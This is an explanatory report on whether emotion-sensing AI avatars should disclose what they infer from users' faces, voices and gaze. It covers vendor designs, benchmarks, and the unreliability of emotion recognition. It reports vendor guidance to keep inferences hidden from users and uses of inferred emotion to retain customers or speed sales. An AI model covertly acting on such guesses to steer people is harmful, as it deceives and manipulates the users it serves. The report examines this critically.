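# Should AI avatars that collect behavioral and biometric data disclose what they are inferring?

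## What a sensing avatar does during a conversation

An AI avatar is a software agent with a visible face or body and a voice that converses with a person in real time. Researchers usually call such agents embodied conversational agents, which *Auditorily Embodied Conversational Agents* (2026) describes as dialogue systems with a virtual or physical body. The avatars discussed here are controlled entirely by software, unlike those in games and virtual worlds, which are often controlled by a person. Some of them observe the user's face, voice and gaze through a camera and microphone, guess the user's state, and adjust what they say to fit, usually without the user learning what they guessed.

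### The insurance conversation

An insurance customer is on a video call with an avatar about a partial payout on her claim. She says "that's fine," but her gaze drops and her voice flattens. The avatar responds to the frustration she has not put into words and explains what covers the remaining balance. Her posture loosens, her tone steadies, and the avatar's delivery becomes warmer.

The example comes from Tavus, which sells the software behind such avatars and uses the scene to explain its perception model, Raven-1. The scene is hypothetical, so it shows what Tavus wants the product to do but is not evidence of how well it works. But it is short and includes most of what people disagree about in this area.

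The system first records the customer through an ordinary camera and microphone on her side, which Tavus says are enough. Raven-1 then combines her flat tone and dropped gaze into a plain-language description, which the large language model receives along with her two words. Tavus says this running description is never more than 300 milliseconds old. The language model uses it and the conversation so far to generate a reply and set how warm it should be, and another component draws the matching face.

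Another avatar company, Anam, demonstrates commentary of this kind in *Building an interactive avatar that understands emotion*. When a user says "my day was rough," the language model receives the sentence with a short note in front of it that the user is sad and looking down. The model has standing instructions to answer such a user briefly and gently. It also writes a stage direction for the speech software, such as a low voice or deliberate pauses. A single guess can therefore change the wording, length and sound of a reply.

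### Signals, inferences and statements

A signal is what a sensor records, such as the customer's dropped gaze or flattened voice. An inference is a conclusion about the person drawn from signals, in this case that she is frustrated. An inference can be wrong even when every signal behind it is right. The customer may have looked down to find a clause in the policy on her desk, and her voice may be flat because she has a cold. Or she may be resigned, having expected less. The inference would then be closer to the truth, though resignation might call for a different reply.

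Anyone with the recording can check whether her gaze dropped, but not whether she was frustrated. She chose the words "that's fine," knows that the insurer has them, and can explain them or take them back. But she did not choose to convey frustration, and she cannot correct that inference unless she knows it exists.

In this conversation, the inference also conflicts with what she says. She accepts the payout, but the software infers that she may have reservations. It may well be right, since people do say "that's fine" when it isn't. Still, she doesn't know that the avatar is acting on an account of her that differs from the one she gave.

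The note in Anam's demonstration mixes the two kinds of information. "Looking down" is close to a measurement, while "sad" is a guess, but the language model receives both in the same form. Anam warns developers that face tracking can register that a mouth is shaped like a smile but cannot establish with certainty what the person feels. The person talking to the avatar doesn't get this warning and hears only the gentler voice.

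Biometric data is data produced by technical processing of a person's body or behavior. It includes measurements of the customer's gaze direction or vocal pitch, but not a typed transcript of "that's fine." Laws differ on whether the data must also be capable of identifying the person, so the same gaze measurement, used the same way, can count as biometric data under one law but not another.

Disclosure means telling users something about the system that they could not easily find out for themselves. It can range from saying only that the agent is an AI to explaining how a guess about the user changed the agent's reply. Nuance Labs' *Meet Emma, the First Nuplex Persona* (2026), the launch page for an on-screen persona released in November, promises that users will always know they are talking to an AI, and the company refuses developers' instructions that would make a persona claim to be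 human. An insurer could keep the same promise, and also tell a customer that the camera is on, without telling her that the software has classified her as frustrated.

### What the customer can see of this

The customer sees a face, hears a voice, and presumably knows that her camera is on, because this is a video call. Her screen never shows the description that went to the language model or the conclusion. She also can't tell whether the avatar's warmth was a response to her or the way it speaks to everyone.

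A camera and a perception model observe the user, but the avatar's face may mislead her about where the sensing happens. Tavus's rendering component generates listening behavior while she is still talking, so that the avatar nods on the beats of her speech. Its eyes also seem to follow her, though they play no part in observing her. The camera and model would keep observing her even if the face on the screen turned away, so she can't tell from the face how closely she is being watched.

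Some of this concealment is deliberate. Anam tells developers that "perception should shape behavior, not become dialogue." It says the avatar should not tell users that it notices them looking away, because that "feels like surveillance." In the demonstration, if the user has seemed distracted for five seconds and the avatar is not speaking, the software prompts a soft line such as "Take your time. No rush." The user has no way of knowing what triggered it. Anam also asks developers to make camera use obvious, get consent for it, and keep the raw labels out of the interface unless the user expects them. Anam thus wants developers to tell people about the camera, but not to keep telling them what the software has concluded from it. This approach has some merit because the labels are so uncertain, and an avatar that told a tired user "you are sad" would be both wrong and unpleasant.

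A similar preference appears in how researchers grade these systems. *VideoFDB* (Mazumdar, Park and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from NVIDIA and the company David AI, uses 237 clips from real two-person video calls to test how conversational agents respond to nonverbal behavior. A language model scores each response from 0 to 5. When the user's face shows an emotion, a warm and fitting reply earns a 4 with "NO need to mention the expression," and the top score doesn't require a mention either. When the user scratches or adjusts their hair, an agent that mentions the gesture at all can score no higher than 2. This scoring is sensible for its purpose, since the standard is natural human conversation and people seldom narrate each other's faces. But it gives a developer who trains for a high score no reason to make an agent reveal what it has noticed, and a reason to keep it from mentioning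 gestures.

Some of the systems in the test did mention what was on camera. MiniOmni2, a small open model, described the picture in its replies to 87% of the clips, and OpenAI's gpt-realtime occasionally opened with phrases like "I can see you're." Mazumdar and colleagues count this as a failure and call it captioning collapse. It is at best a limited form of disclosure, since a caption can describe the picture without giving any conclusion about the person. A smaller OpenAI model had the opposite problem, with replies that were close paraphrases of each other whether the camera was on or off. This matters for the insurance customer because she might find it hard to tell a system that ignores her face from one that reads it closely without telling her.

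### Where such avatars are in use

Sensing avatars existed before the current products. *Your Robot Will Feel You Now* (2026), a review of empathy in robots and embodied agents, names SAL as one of the first systems to process a user's video, audio and speech in real time and respond with facial and verbal feedback. Developers can now assemble such a system from commercial services, and large companies sell finished versions.

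Customer service is the most visible market. On September 24, 2026, *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Live with Live Avatar* (Chang and Zheng, 2026) announced a feature that gives Google's conversational AI a face. It is open only to business customers. *Google's new Gemini Live Avatars want to make support bots feel more human* (McNeal, 2026) gives the example of an avatar that checks a guest into a hotel while the two talk about something else. MediaPost's *Google Launches Conversational Avatar* (2026) describes the feature as an experience that "listens, sees and speaks." However, an avatar could use a camera to read a booking slip without inferring anything about the guest's mood. Google has gone further with voice, and eWeek's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* reports that an earlier model without an avatar picks up frustration or confusion from a speaker's tone and speed.

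The video company Kaltura markets its avatars on their ability to read emotions. Its August 2026 press release, carried by IT Business Net as *Kaltura Introduces Real-Time Emotional Intelligence for Agentic Avatars* (2026), describes avatars that interpret a user's tone and conversational intent and respond with matching expressions. In support calls, they are meant to recognize distress and calm things down. In sales, they are meant to move from informative to reassuring to enthusiastic as the buyer's intent shifts.

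Avatars are also used for training, often playing the difficult party. Kaltura offers avatars that play skeptical prospects and frustrated customers so employees can practice. Tavus suggests that a new claims adjuster could rehearse a first call with an avatar coach. *AffAdapt* (2026), a research system, lets people practice sensitive, high-stakes conversations by voice with a character whose simulated emotional state changes with how they treat it. At the end of a session, the system reports how that state changed. A planned virtual-reality version could also react to posture and gaze.

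In health, the best-documented systems are research projects. *Mind Companion* (2026) presents an embodied psychotherapy agent that runs on a language model. It refers to the earlier SimSensei, a virtual interviewer that combined sensing through several channels with conversational skill to detect distress. Companies are also considering the sector, and Tavus lists billing, patient intake and after-hours support among potential uses.

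Some AI companions are characters on a screen, such as the emotional-support character in the demonstration that Anam describes. Others are physical robots. Mehrotra (2026), in *China's UBTech unveils eerily lifelike companion robots*, reports on humanoid robots that learn routines and recognize emotions, and that the company wants people to live with. A person sitting opposite one of these robots faces the same uncertainty about what it has inferred as a person talking to an on-screen avatar.

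### Two questions

The insurance customer might be owed notice that software is interpreting her face and voice, an account of what it guessed, or a chance to refuse or correct it. A good human claims handler would also have noticed her voice and responded more gently, and nobody expects the handler to announce it, so one could argue that she is owed only a fair payout and a polite call. But she knows roughly what a person can pick up from her face, because she can do it herself, and she doesn't know what Raven-1 can pick up.

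It also matters whose interests the avatar's guess serves. The claimant may simply appreciate some patience. But she may have been about to dispute the payout, in which case a warm explanation at the right moment could help her or could help the insurer close the file. Vendors are fairly open about offering both kinds of benefit. The Kaltura release in IT Business Net mentions calming distressed customers, as well as retaining them and speeding up sales. What users are owed may also depend on the setting. Anam itself says that coaching and healthcare apps should not treat camera signals the same way.

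A humanlike presence might make people worse at judging when to trust a system. Their trust is calibrated if they rely on the system when it is right and not when it is wrong. People often like humanlike agents. *Your Robot Will Feel You Now* recounts a controlled study from 2013 in which participants strongly preferred an empathic virtual health counselor to a neutral one and to plain text. But a person can prefer an adviser without being any better at telling its good advice from its bad. If a humanlike presence does distort judgment, a notice at the start of the call may not correct this, and the insurance customer would need more than information. Otherwise, telling her plainly what the software is doing might be mostly enough.

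## How face, voice and gaze become a guess about a person's state

Affective computing, the field behind these avatars, takes its name from the work of Rosalind Picard, an engineer at MIT. Picard (1997), in *Affective Computing*, defined it as computing that relates to, arises from or deliberately influences emotions. The idea was ridiculed at first. Picard (2010), in an article also titled *Affective Computing*, recalled that a journal rejected an early paper and that one reviewer thought it better suited to an in-flight magazine.

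Picard argues that only the person who has a feeling can fully recognize it. Software has to infer it from expressions, behavior and the situation, so the fair standard is how well another person would do. In the 1990s, one program took about five minutes to process a single facial expression. Avatars now do this during a conversation, but the steps are much the same: record the person, measure the recording, combine the measurements and draw a conclusion.

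### From a recording to measurements

Facial measurement draws heavily on the Facial Action Coding System, developed by the psychologist Paul Ekman and colleagues, which breaks expressions down into the muscle movements that produce them, called action units. In anger, for example, people typically lower their brows, draw them together and tighten their lips. The demonstration that Anam describes uses MediaPipe, a Google face tracker, in a similar way. It locates points on the user's face eight times a second and each time produces 52 scores for movements such as a rising mouth corner or an opening jaw, along with the angle of the head.

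The traditional measurements of the voice are pitch, loudness, speed and pauses. In the summary that Picard reprinted, sad speech is slower, quieter and slightly lower than neutral speech, with a narrower range of pitch. Angry speech is louder and higher, with a wider range.

Newer systems mostly use measurements that a neural network learns. *Multimodal Emotion Recognition with High-level Speech and Text Features* (2021) describes one such network, wav2vec 2.0, which takes in 25 milliseconds of sound at a time and moves forward in steps of 20. The smaller version outputs 768 numbers at each step, so a customer's one-second "that's fine" becomes about 38,000 numbers. These learned features outperform hand-designed ones, according to *Efficient Finetuning for Dimensional Speech Emotion Recognition in the Age of Transformers* (2025). But none of these numbers has a name like "pitch," which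 makes it harder to tell the customer what in her voice led to the guess.

Eye trackers record where a person is looking, how long the eyes rest on one spot (a fixation) and how wide the pupils are. Pupils also respond to light, including light from the screen, so their width is an ambiguous signal. Most users have only a webcam, and in *Investigating Mutual Gaze in Real-Time LLM-Driven Avatar Interaction on 2D Screens*, Drewes, Dinc and Alt (2026) consider webcam trackers not yet accurate enough to detect eye contact. Anam's demonstration uses only six categories: at the camera, left, right, up, down and absent. These can show that the insurance customer has looked down, but not what she is looking at.

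### From measurements to a guess

The simplest way to turn measurements into an emotion label is with a set of rules. Anam's demonstration labels the user happy when the average score for the two mouth corners rises above 0.45. It labels the user surprised when the score for the inner brow or the jaw passes 0.55, so it might also label a wide yawn as surprise.

The raw scores flicker, so the software smooths them and switches to a new emotion only after it has lasted four frames, about half a second. The smile score must also fall below 0.30 before "happy" ends. A fading smile at 0.35 still counts as happy, even though that score is too low to trigger the label. These rules are meant to keep the avatar's voice from switching abruptly between moods, not to make the guesses more accurate.

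Research systems usually learn the link between measurements and emotions from labeled examples. A trained classifier gives each emotion on its list a score, *z*, and a standard formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

*p*(label) = exp(*z* of that label) ÷ the sum of exp(*z*) over all labels on the list

Here exp(*z*) is *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *z*. The formula ensures that the probabilities are all positive and add up to 1. The table applies it to the insurance customer, with invented numbers. Each channel adds to or subtracts from a label's score.

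| Label | Face | Voice | Words | Total score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resigned | 0.8 | 1.4 | −0.4 | 1.8 | 42% |
| Frustrated | 0.9 | 1.0 | −0.4 | 1.5 | 31% |
| Neutral | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 23% |
| Pleased | −0.9 | −0.8 | 1.2 | −0.5 | 4% |

From her words alone, the same formula would make "pleased" the most likely label, at 48%. Adding her face and voice changes the top label, but the result also depends on which labels the developer lists. Without "resigned" on the list, the same recording would put frustration first, at 53%. The percentages divide certainty among the labels the developer supplied, and whether a 42% guess is right 42% of the time is a separate question.

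Adding up scores is the most basic way to combine channels. *Multimodal Emotion Recognition with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems that merge the channels earlier, so that one channel can change how the model interprets another. The survey describes conflict between channels as a practical problem that researchers have not explored much. The channels in the insurance scene conflict in this way.

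A system's guesses also depend on the examples it learns from. People disagree about what emotion a clip shows, so good labels need several annotators and are expensive. Zhang and colleagues list many training sets labeled by a model, alone or with some human help, including one with more than 115,000 samples. A system trained on such a set partly learns to reproduce another system's guesses. Even human labels usually record what an observer thought the person in the clip felt, which may be wrong.

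### Three forms of output

A label is the easiest output for other software to use, but it leaves out a lot. If the classifier in the table passes on only "resigned," the language model receives no indication that "frustrated" scored almost as high. Anam's demonstration passes on labels without probabilities, and its list has only five emotions (neutral, happy, sad, surprised and thoughtful), so it could not label the insurance customer frustrated. Anam's published function for turning the user's state into words also has no line for a downward gaze, so as published it would report only "sad."

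Some systems instead place a person's state on continuous scales. Valence runs from negative to positive, and arousal, or activation, runs from calm to excited. *Usefulness of Emotional Prosody in Neural Machine Translation* (2024) used a speech model that outputs these two numbers and a third, dominance, which represents the sense of control. For the customer, a system might report a valence of 0.3 and an arousal of 0.35 on scales from 0 to 1 (these figures are also invented). When her tone steadies, the valence might rise to 0.45, a change too small to produce a new label. But different emotions can share a position. Picard gives the example of intense fear and intense anger, which are both negative and high in arousal but call for very different replies.

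On these scales, the insurance customer's flat, quiet voice is closer to the traditional description of sadness than to that of anger. Angry people sometimes lower their voices, as Picard noted, but little in her signals points specifically to frustration. Frustration is a plausible reading mainly because she has just learned that the insurer will pay only part of her claim.

This supports using the third form of output, a description in words like those from Tavus's Raven-1. Given a description of how her voice flattened and her gaze dropped as she accepted the partial payout, the language model can connect the change to its likely cause without picking from a fixed list. A customer could also read such a description without help, but would probably need "valence 0.3" explained.

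A sentence is harder to check, though. A language model writes it one piece of a word at a time, usually by applying the same softmax formula to its whole vocabulary instead of to four emotions. The resulting probabilities are for the next piece of text, so they don't measure how likely it is that the customer is frustrated. A description can also mix measurements with guesses, as the note in Anam's demonstration does. Zhang and colleagues report that researchers have begun to build tests that detect when a model has made up its emotional reasoning.

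### From the guess to the avatar's reply

The language model generates the reply, but the system must also time it. Tavus uses a separate model, Sparrow-1, to predict from the words and sound of the user's speech whether they have finished. The company acknowledges that the sooner the system commits to a reply, the less of the speaker's tone and expression it can use. The phrase "that's fine" provides about a second of speech.

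Another component then draws the face. Tavus says its renderer, Phoenix-4, has more than ten controllable emotional states and produces 40 frames a second, including while the user is talking. Many other avatars animate the face from the agent's own audio. Mazumdar and colleagues tested two of these, from Anam and Keyframe, on top of a Google speech model. The median delay was 2.8 seconds for one and 3.5 for the other, compared with 0.9 for people. On how well their nods, smiles and other cues suited the moment, the avatars scored 1.7 and 1.1 out of 5, while people scored 3.2. Because these faces follow the agent's speech, they cannot react while the user speaks. A sympathetic look comes from the sound of the reply, and the user's own face affects it only indirectly, if at all.

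### Models without an emotion label

In the process described so far, the guess is produced at a separate stage, so a developer could in principle save it and look at it. Some newer systems have no such stage. *Reflecting Twice before Speaking with Empathy* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the older chain, which turns speech into text, writes a reply and reads it aloud, with end-to-end models that take in sound directly and produce speech. The older chain loses the tone of voice unless a separate component describes it, while an end-to-end model can respond to the tone without ever producing a label such as "frustrated." Google built the ability to respond to tone into Gemini 2.5, which it has since replaced with newer models. Google's *Advanced audio dialog and generation with Gemini 2.5* says that the same words spoken differently can lead to very different conversations.

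A model can infer something about a person's state without labeling it. In *Represented but Ignored*, Peng and Nuchged (2026) studied four models that take in audio and answer in text. They used recordings with the same or nearly the same words but different tones, such as a happy and a sad reading of one sentence. In eight of eleven combinations of model and task, they could recover the correct tone from the model's internal states. Yet in seven of the eleven, the model's answers used the tone less than when a written note stated it. Altering the internal states directly shifted the answers in the expected direction, so the information could affect the output even when the model underused it.

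Spoken replies show a similar gap. *TASTE2* (2026) describes a benchmark, EchoMind, that keeps the transcript fixed and changes only the vocal style. Models could detect the style and still fail to adapt their replies. An insurer using such a model might therefore be unable to tell whether a customer's flat voice had changed what the avatar told her. It could compare replies to the same words spoken in different tones, but the saved conversation alone wouldn't be enough to tell.

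Video is further behind. Mazumdar and colleagues found that conversational models typically take in one video frame a second, too few to catch cues that pass within a second or two. The one model with an adjustable rate did best at two frames a second, and its speech became less coherent at higher rates. When they ran their tests, no publicly available model both took in and produced live video, so the avatar's face had to come from a separate component.

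Developers can also design an end-to-end model to keep a readable record of its guesses, as Jia and colleagues did with their speech model, ReEmpathy. It alternates between short stretches of speech, which the user hears, and short stretches of unspoken text, in which it assesses how well its reply fits the user's emotional state. The training material was largely artificial. GPT-4 wrote the dialogues used to train the system's evaluator, and a speech synthesizer voiced them from 140 recordings.

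### An avatar that reacts to gaze

A system can also adapt to a signal without inferring emotion. Drewes and colleagues, at LMU Munich, built an avatar that asked quiz questions and reacted to where the user was looking. If the user looked at it for at least 0.3 seconds, it looked back. After 3.6 seconds of eye contact it looked away for a little over a second, as people tend to do. Seventeen participants each talked to this version and to one whose eye movements did not respond to them. They knew that an eye tracker was running, but not that the avatar's gaze was part of the experiment.

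With the reactive avatar, mutual gaze rose from 3% of the time to 31%. Participants looked at the avatar 46% of the time instead of 52%, in shorter glances, and they broke eye contact more often but more briefly. Several said they had noticed no difference between the versions. Participants' ratings of the two did not differ significantly. Eight found the reactive one more natural, six chose the other, and three saw no difference.

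The study is small, and it doesn't isolate the effect of the avatar reacting to users. The reactive avatar also looked at people 55% of the time, compared with 8% for the other avatar, and people might look away more simply because they are being stared at more. A fairer comparison would use an avatar that looked at users just as much but at unrelated moments. Even so, the result suggests that an avatar's gaze can change people's behavior without their noticing. A notice that listed only the emotions a system infers would omit this effect, because the avatar inferred none.

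### What else the same signals carry

The recording used to guess whether a customer is frustrated also contains information about who they are, since, as Picard pointed out, faces and voices convey identity. Developers have adapted wav2vec 2.0, the network that produces features for emotion recognition, to recognize and verify speakers as well. Better emotion recognition may also require a more personal record. People differ in how expressive they are, so Picard expected that software would have to learn each user's normal range before it could interpret a change. The insurer would then have to keep a profile of how this customer usually looks and sounds.

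Developers often intend voice models to use age and gender. Jia and colleagues list both among the cues that end-to-end speech models can process, and they trained their own model on about 45,000 Chinese dialogues annotated for emotion, age and gender. *ParaS2S* (2025), a benchmark for voice models, tests whether spoken replies take account of emotion, sarcasm, age and gender. So a model that answers an older-sounding customer differently may be doing what its developer wanted. The customer could benefit from a slower explanation, or get a simplified one she didn't need.

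Health is hard to separate from emotion in a recording. If the customer's voice is flat because she has a cold, the recording contains information about her health. The virtual interviewer SimSensei was designed to detect signs of distress. An insurer's avatar might not be designed for that but still collect much of the same material, which the insurer could analyze later if it kept the recording.

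## How often the guess is right

Suppose the avatar infers that the insurance customer is frustrated. To score that guess, researchers must first decide what counts as the right answer. They can ask an actor to look frustrated and check whether the software's guess matches the instruction, have other people judge a recording of the customer, or ask the customer herself. Software can do well on one standard and badly on another, so an accuracy figure means little unless the reader knows which standard the researchers used.

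### Actors, observers and the person herself

Acted expressions are convenient for testing because the instruction given to the actor determines the label. *Faking It Isn't Making It* (Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo, 2025) reports that two-thirds of face-perception studies in psychology and neuroscience between 2000 and 2020 used just four sources of mostly posed pictures. For some of these pictures, researchers told people which muscles to move and never mentioned an emotion. A high score on posed pictures shows that software can recognize the face that disgust is supposed to produce, but not that it can detect disgust, because the people pictured didn't need to feel any.

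Professional actors don't use a distinct facial expression for each emotion. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions* examined photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. Of 13 emotions, the actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with even moderate consistency.

Observers' labels are the usual standard for recordings of ordinary behavior, though they can differ from what the person felt. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) measured this difference for speech. The researchers trained models on podcast clips that observers had labeled, then tested them on 273 unscripted monologues whose speakers had rated their own state right afterward. Their measure of agreement is 1 when two sets of ratings match and about 0 when they are unrelated. The audio model's estimates of how calm or excited speakers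 were scored 0.48 against observers' ratings and 0.03 against speakers' own ratings. The best text model's estimates of how positive or negative speakers felt scored 0.64 against observers' ratings and about 0.3 against speakers' own.

The observers did no better, since their ratings of excitement had essentially no agreement with the speakers' ratings. Picard's standard for such software was how well another person would do, and in this case that standard was low.

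El-Tawil and colleagues report a more encouraging result, using a language model to estimate how much each monologue mattered to its speaker. A text model's agreement with the speakers about positive and negative feeling reached 0.8 on the most personal monologues and was near zero on the least personal. A claim that the insurer has only partly paid probably matters to the customer. But "that's fine" gives a model very little text to work with, and knowing that she feels negative wouldn't show whether she is frustrated or resigned.

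Written accounts show a similar gap. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) describes a study by Troiano and colleagues in which people wrote about an event that had made them feel a particular emotion. When readers inferred how the writers had judged the event, they agreed more with one another than with the writers.

People's reports of their own emotions can also be wrong, because they may not notice an emotional state or may lack the words for it. Self-report is still the natural standard when the avatar tells a customer "you seem frustrated," since she will compare that statement with what she feels. If the avatar only softens its voice, it may be enough for its guess to match what an attentive stranger would notice.

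### What a face shows

The best-known challenge to emotion recognition is *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019), a review by five scientists who work on emotion, the brain and computer vision. It examines the common belief that each of six emotions (anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise) has a recognizable facial expression. For these expressions to help software recognize emotions, people must usually make each one when they feel the matching emotion and seldom otherwise.

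On the first requirement, an analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants found that people in an emotional episode made the expected face about 22% of the time, ranging from 11% to 35% depending on the emotion. The correlation between the strength of the expression and the measured emotion averaged 0.31. There is little evidence on the second requirement, because most studies don't report how often the face appears without the emotion. But people do make these faces without the emotion. They scowl when they concentrate, for example. And in two studies of judo fighters who had just won, a smile that psychologists associate with real happiness depended more on whether the winners were engaging with an audience than on how happy they said they were.

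Other sensors don't make the inference reliable. In anger, the skin's electrical conductance can rise, fall or stay the same, and Barrett and colleagues found no bodily measure that reliably identifies one emotion. They conclude that the expected facial expressions are too unreliable to justify inferring a person's emotional state from them, though not that faces are meaningless.

Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021) found similar numbers in a later analysis, *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* The complete predicted expression accompanied its emotion 13% of the time, or 23% when partial expressions were included. The correlation between emotion and expression was 0.30.

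Defenders of a stronger link accept these numbers but interpret them differently. In *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), Witkower, Rule and Tracy point out that the association is as much as 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks faces and feelings are unrelated. But a correlation of 0.3 means that differences in expression account for about 9% of the differences in emotion. An association of that size can support a theory, but it doesn't help much in judging what one customer feels on one call.

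Another defense is that the older studies measured too little. In Emotion Researcher's *Debate*, the psychologists Dacher Keltner and Daniel Cordaro grant that some emotions have no distinct facial expression, but argue that people also signal emotion through gaze, voice, head movement, posture and touch, and through how these change over time. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, which used richer measurements, gives this some support. It used 45,231 videos of people's reactions, recorded in North America, Europe and Japan, and identified 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish emotional experiences. If Keltner and Cordaro are right, an avatar that combines several channels has a better chance of guessing correctly than the face-only software that Barrett and colleagues considered. Tests could show whether it does better in practice.

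### How current models do

General-purpose models match observers' labels for photographed faces far more often than chance, but they are still often wrong. *Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 11,072 faces, with a list of seven or eight emotions to choose from. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, chose the observers' label 61.55% of the time. Most models recognized happiness in over 80% of cases, but the best result for contempt was about 20%. An insurer trying to identify unhappy customers would be relying on the less accurate end of that range.

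Newer work suggests that such tests understate the models' ability. In *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models*, Hallmen, Deuser and colleagues (2026) used 2,500 portraits that four psychology experts had each rated for 40 emotions. They asked each model one yes-or-no question per emotion and recorded the probability it gave to "yes," instead of having it write out its ratings. On the five emotions where the experts agreed most, this raised the average agreement of eleven models with an individual expert from 0.425 to 0.553. Agreement between two experts was 0.468. All eleven models matched an expert better than a second expert did, though only one beat the pooled judgment of three experts.

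That is a real improvement on the observer standard, but the portraits show people invented by image generators, so there are no actual feelings to check the models' or the experts' ratings against. The experts also sometimes disagreed widely. On a scale from 0 to 7, one expert rated the relief in one portrait at 7, another rated it at 3, and two saw none.

People also disagree about what moving faces express. For *Chehre*, Azari, Stanley and colleagues (2026) recorded students acting out 40 emojis, transferred the movements to synthetic faces, and had about 30 people judge each of 2,111 clips. The judges' agreement on the best label was 0.305, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so there is often no single right answer for a model to find. A model's assigned personality also affected what it reported. When told to be unfriendly and dominant, one model described the same expression as more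 desperate and annoyed. Developers routinely give avatars a personality, so an insurer could change the moods its avatar reports for customers by rewriting the avatar's instructions.

Models may also make little use of movement. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) shuffled the frames of each video. One general model, Qwen3-VL, scored 0.551 with the frames in order and 0.554 with them shuffled. A specialized emotion model dropped from 0.573 to 0.480, so the order did contain useful information. The insurance customer's gaze drops and posture loosens over time, and a model that treats a video as a set of separate images could miss those changes.

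Tests on people who aren't performing for the camera are rarer. *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused* (Hong, Kulić and Tian, 2026) used 36 clips of people building a bird feeder with a robot's help. The researchers compared written descriptions of each person's emotions by turning the text into numbers and measuring similarity. Gemini 2.5 Flash's descriptions scored 0.860 against those of human observers. An older system, whose whole output might be "neutral person, scissors, chair", scored 0.771, so even a sparse description can score high on this measure. When the researchers made Gemini choose from seven emotion labels, its advantage on emotion was no longer statistically significant. In a second study, 40 people worked with a delivery robot that made a deliberate mistake. They preferred the robot when it adapted its apology to the emotion Gemini had inferred, though people can like an adapted apology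 even when the inference is wrong.

### A test during live conversation

*Evaluating multimodal emotion recognition in proactive conversational agents* (Dragut, Lacuesta and colleagues, 2026) reports a small user study that comes closest to testing the insurance scene. Twenty people aged 22 to 90 each had two conversations of about five minutes with a humanoid robot that took the initiative and tried to evoke a chosen emotion. One program classified their facial expressions, and a GPT-4 model separately analyzed what they said. After each conversation, the participants reported what they had felt.

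Participants mostly reported happiness (14 of the 40 conversations), calm (9) or attention (8). The face-analysis program reported disgust 14 times and anger 11 times. It reported disgust for five of the eight people who said they had been attentive. Dragut and colleagues call this a poker-face effect, meaning that people talking to a machine look serious and concentrated even when enjoying themselves.

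The face program guessed correctly in five of 21 conversations, or 23.8%. This count excludes conversations in which the person reported something the program had no label for, such as calm. Guessing at random among its six emotions would be right 16.7% of the time, and with so few conversations, luck could easily explain the difference.

The text analysis did better, scoring 45% even though it had more emotions to choose from. It identified 12 of the 14 happy conversations but only one of the eight attentive ones. A program that always answered "happiness" would have scored 35%, so the margin is modest. The analysis also confused emotions people described with emotions they were feeling, so someone who recalled having once been scared could be labeled as scared now.

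The study used a simple face program, and a current model might do much better, but it would still have to read the same serious expressions. Words seem to be the stronger evidence here, which counts against the avatar's approach in the insurance scene, where it sets aside the customer's words in favor of her face and voice.

Users may not notice when the guess is wrong. In *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (Quan, Ding and colleagues, 2026), 19 people used a text-based support companion for two weeks, over 1,093 sessions. Whether they felt understood had little to do with how closely the companion's numerical estimates of their emotions matched their own ratings. They felt understood when it explored their situation and acknowledged their feelings.

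### Who gets misread

Average accuracy can hide large differences between people. Cultural differences are the most studied, and they are one of the European Commission's reasons for doubting the science. Researchers showed Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea photographs that Ekman had taken of another people there, and the islanders chose the emotions he had assigned no more often than expected by chance. They saw a threat in the wide-eyed, gasping face labeled as fear in Western textbooks. Barrett and colleagues could not find a single study that systematically measured the spontaneous expressions of people in remote cultures, so nobody knows how often software would misjudge them.

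Guesses can differ by race even within one country. In 2018, Lauren Rhue ran photographs of professional basketball players through two commercial systems and found that both assigned more negative emotions to Black players than to white players. The people who supply the labels are often a narrow group too. *Chehre*'s annotators came from one North American university and averaged about 20 years old.

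Disability can break the link between feeling and expression. Dawel and colleagues describe patients with neurological damage who can smile on request but don't smile spontaneously at something pleasant, and others who smile spontaneously but can't on request. Parkinson's disease can leave a face nearly still. Software that uses smiles to detect whether a customer is pleased would get such a person wrong on every call, and a better camera wouldn't help. Studies often leave these people out. Dragut and colleagues, for example, excluded anyone with a known neurological disorder.

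### What "you seem frustrated" would mean

Even a fairly good detector can be wrong about most of the people it flags. Take 1,000 insurance customers, of whom 10% are frustrated. The detector catches 70% of the frustrated ones and wrongly flags 20% of the rest. (These rates are invented, but not unkind to the technology.)

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frustrated | 70 | 30 | 100 |
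| Not frustrated | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| Total | 250 | 750 | 1,000 |

Of the 250 people the detector flags, 70 (28%) are frustrated. False alarms outnumber correct flags because people who aren't frustrated outnumber those who are by nine to one. A vendor could truthfully advertise the detector as 79% accurate, since it classifies 790 of the 1,000 people correctly, but a program that never flagged anyone would classify 900 correctly.

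If the avatar told every flagged customer "you seem frustrated," it would be wrong 72% of the time, and some of the customers it misjudged might believe it. "You may be frustrated" is more honest but still suggests better odds than 28%. A question such as "Does that amount work for you?" would serve the frustrated customers without telling the other 180 anything false about themselves, but none of them would know that the software had flagged them.

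How often the detector's flags are right depends heavily on how common frustration is. Among customers who have just heard that the insurer will pay only part of their claim, perhaps half are frustrated. In that group, 78% of the customers flagged by the same detector would be frustrated. So the insurer can't apply one accuracy figure from a vendor to every kind of call, including in a notice to customers.

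The harm from a mistaken flag depends on how it is used. Speaking more gently to someone who didn't need it does little harm, but a note in a customer's file wrongly describing her as hostile could affect her next claim.

### The avatar at the border

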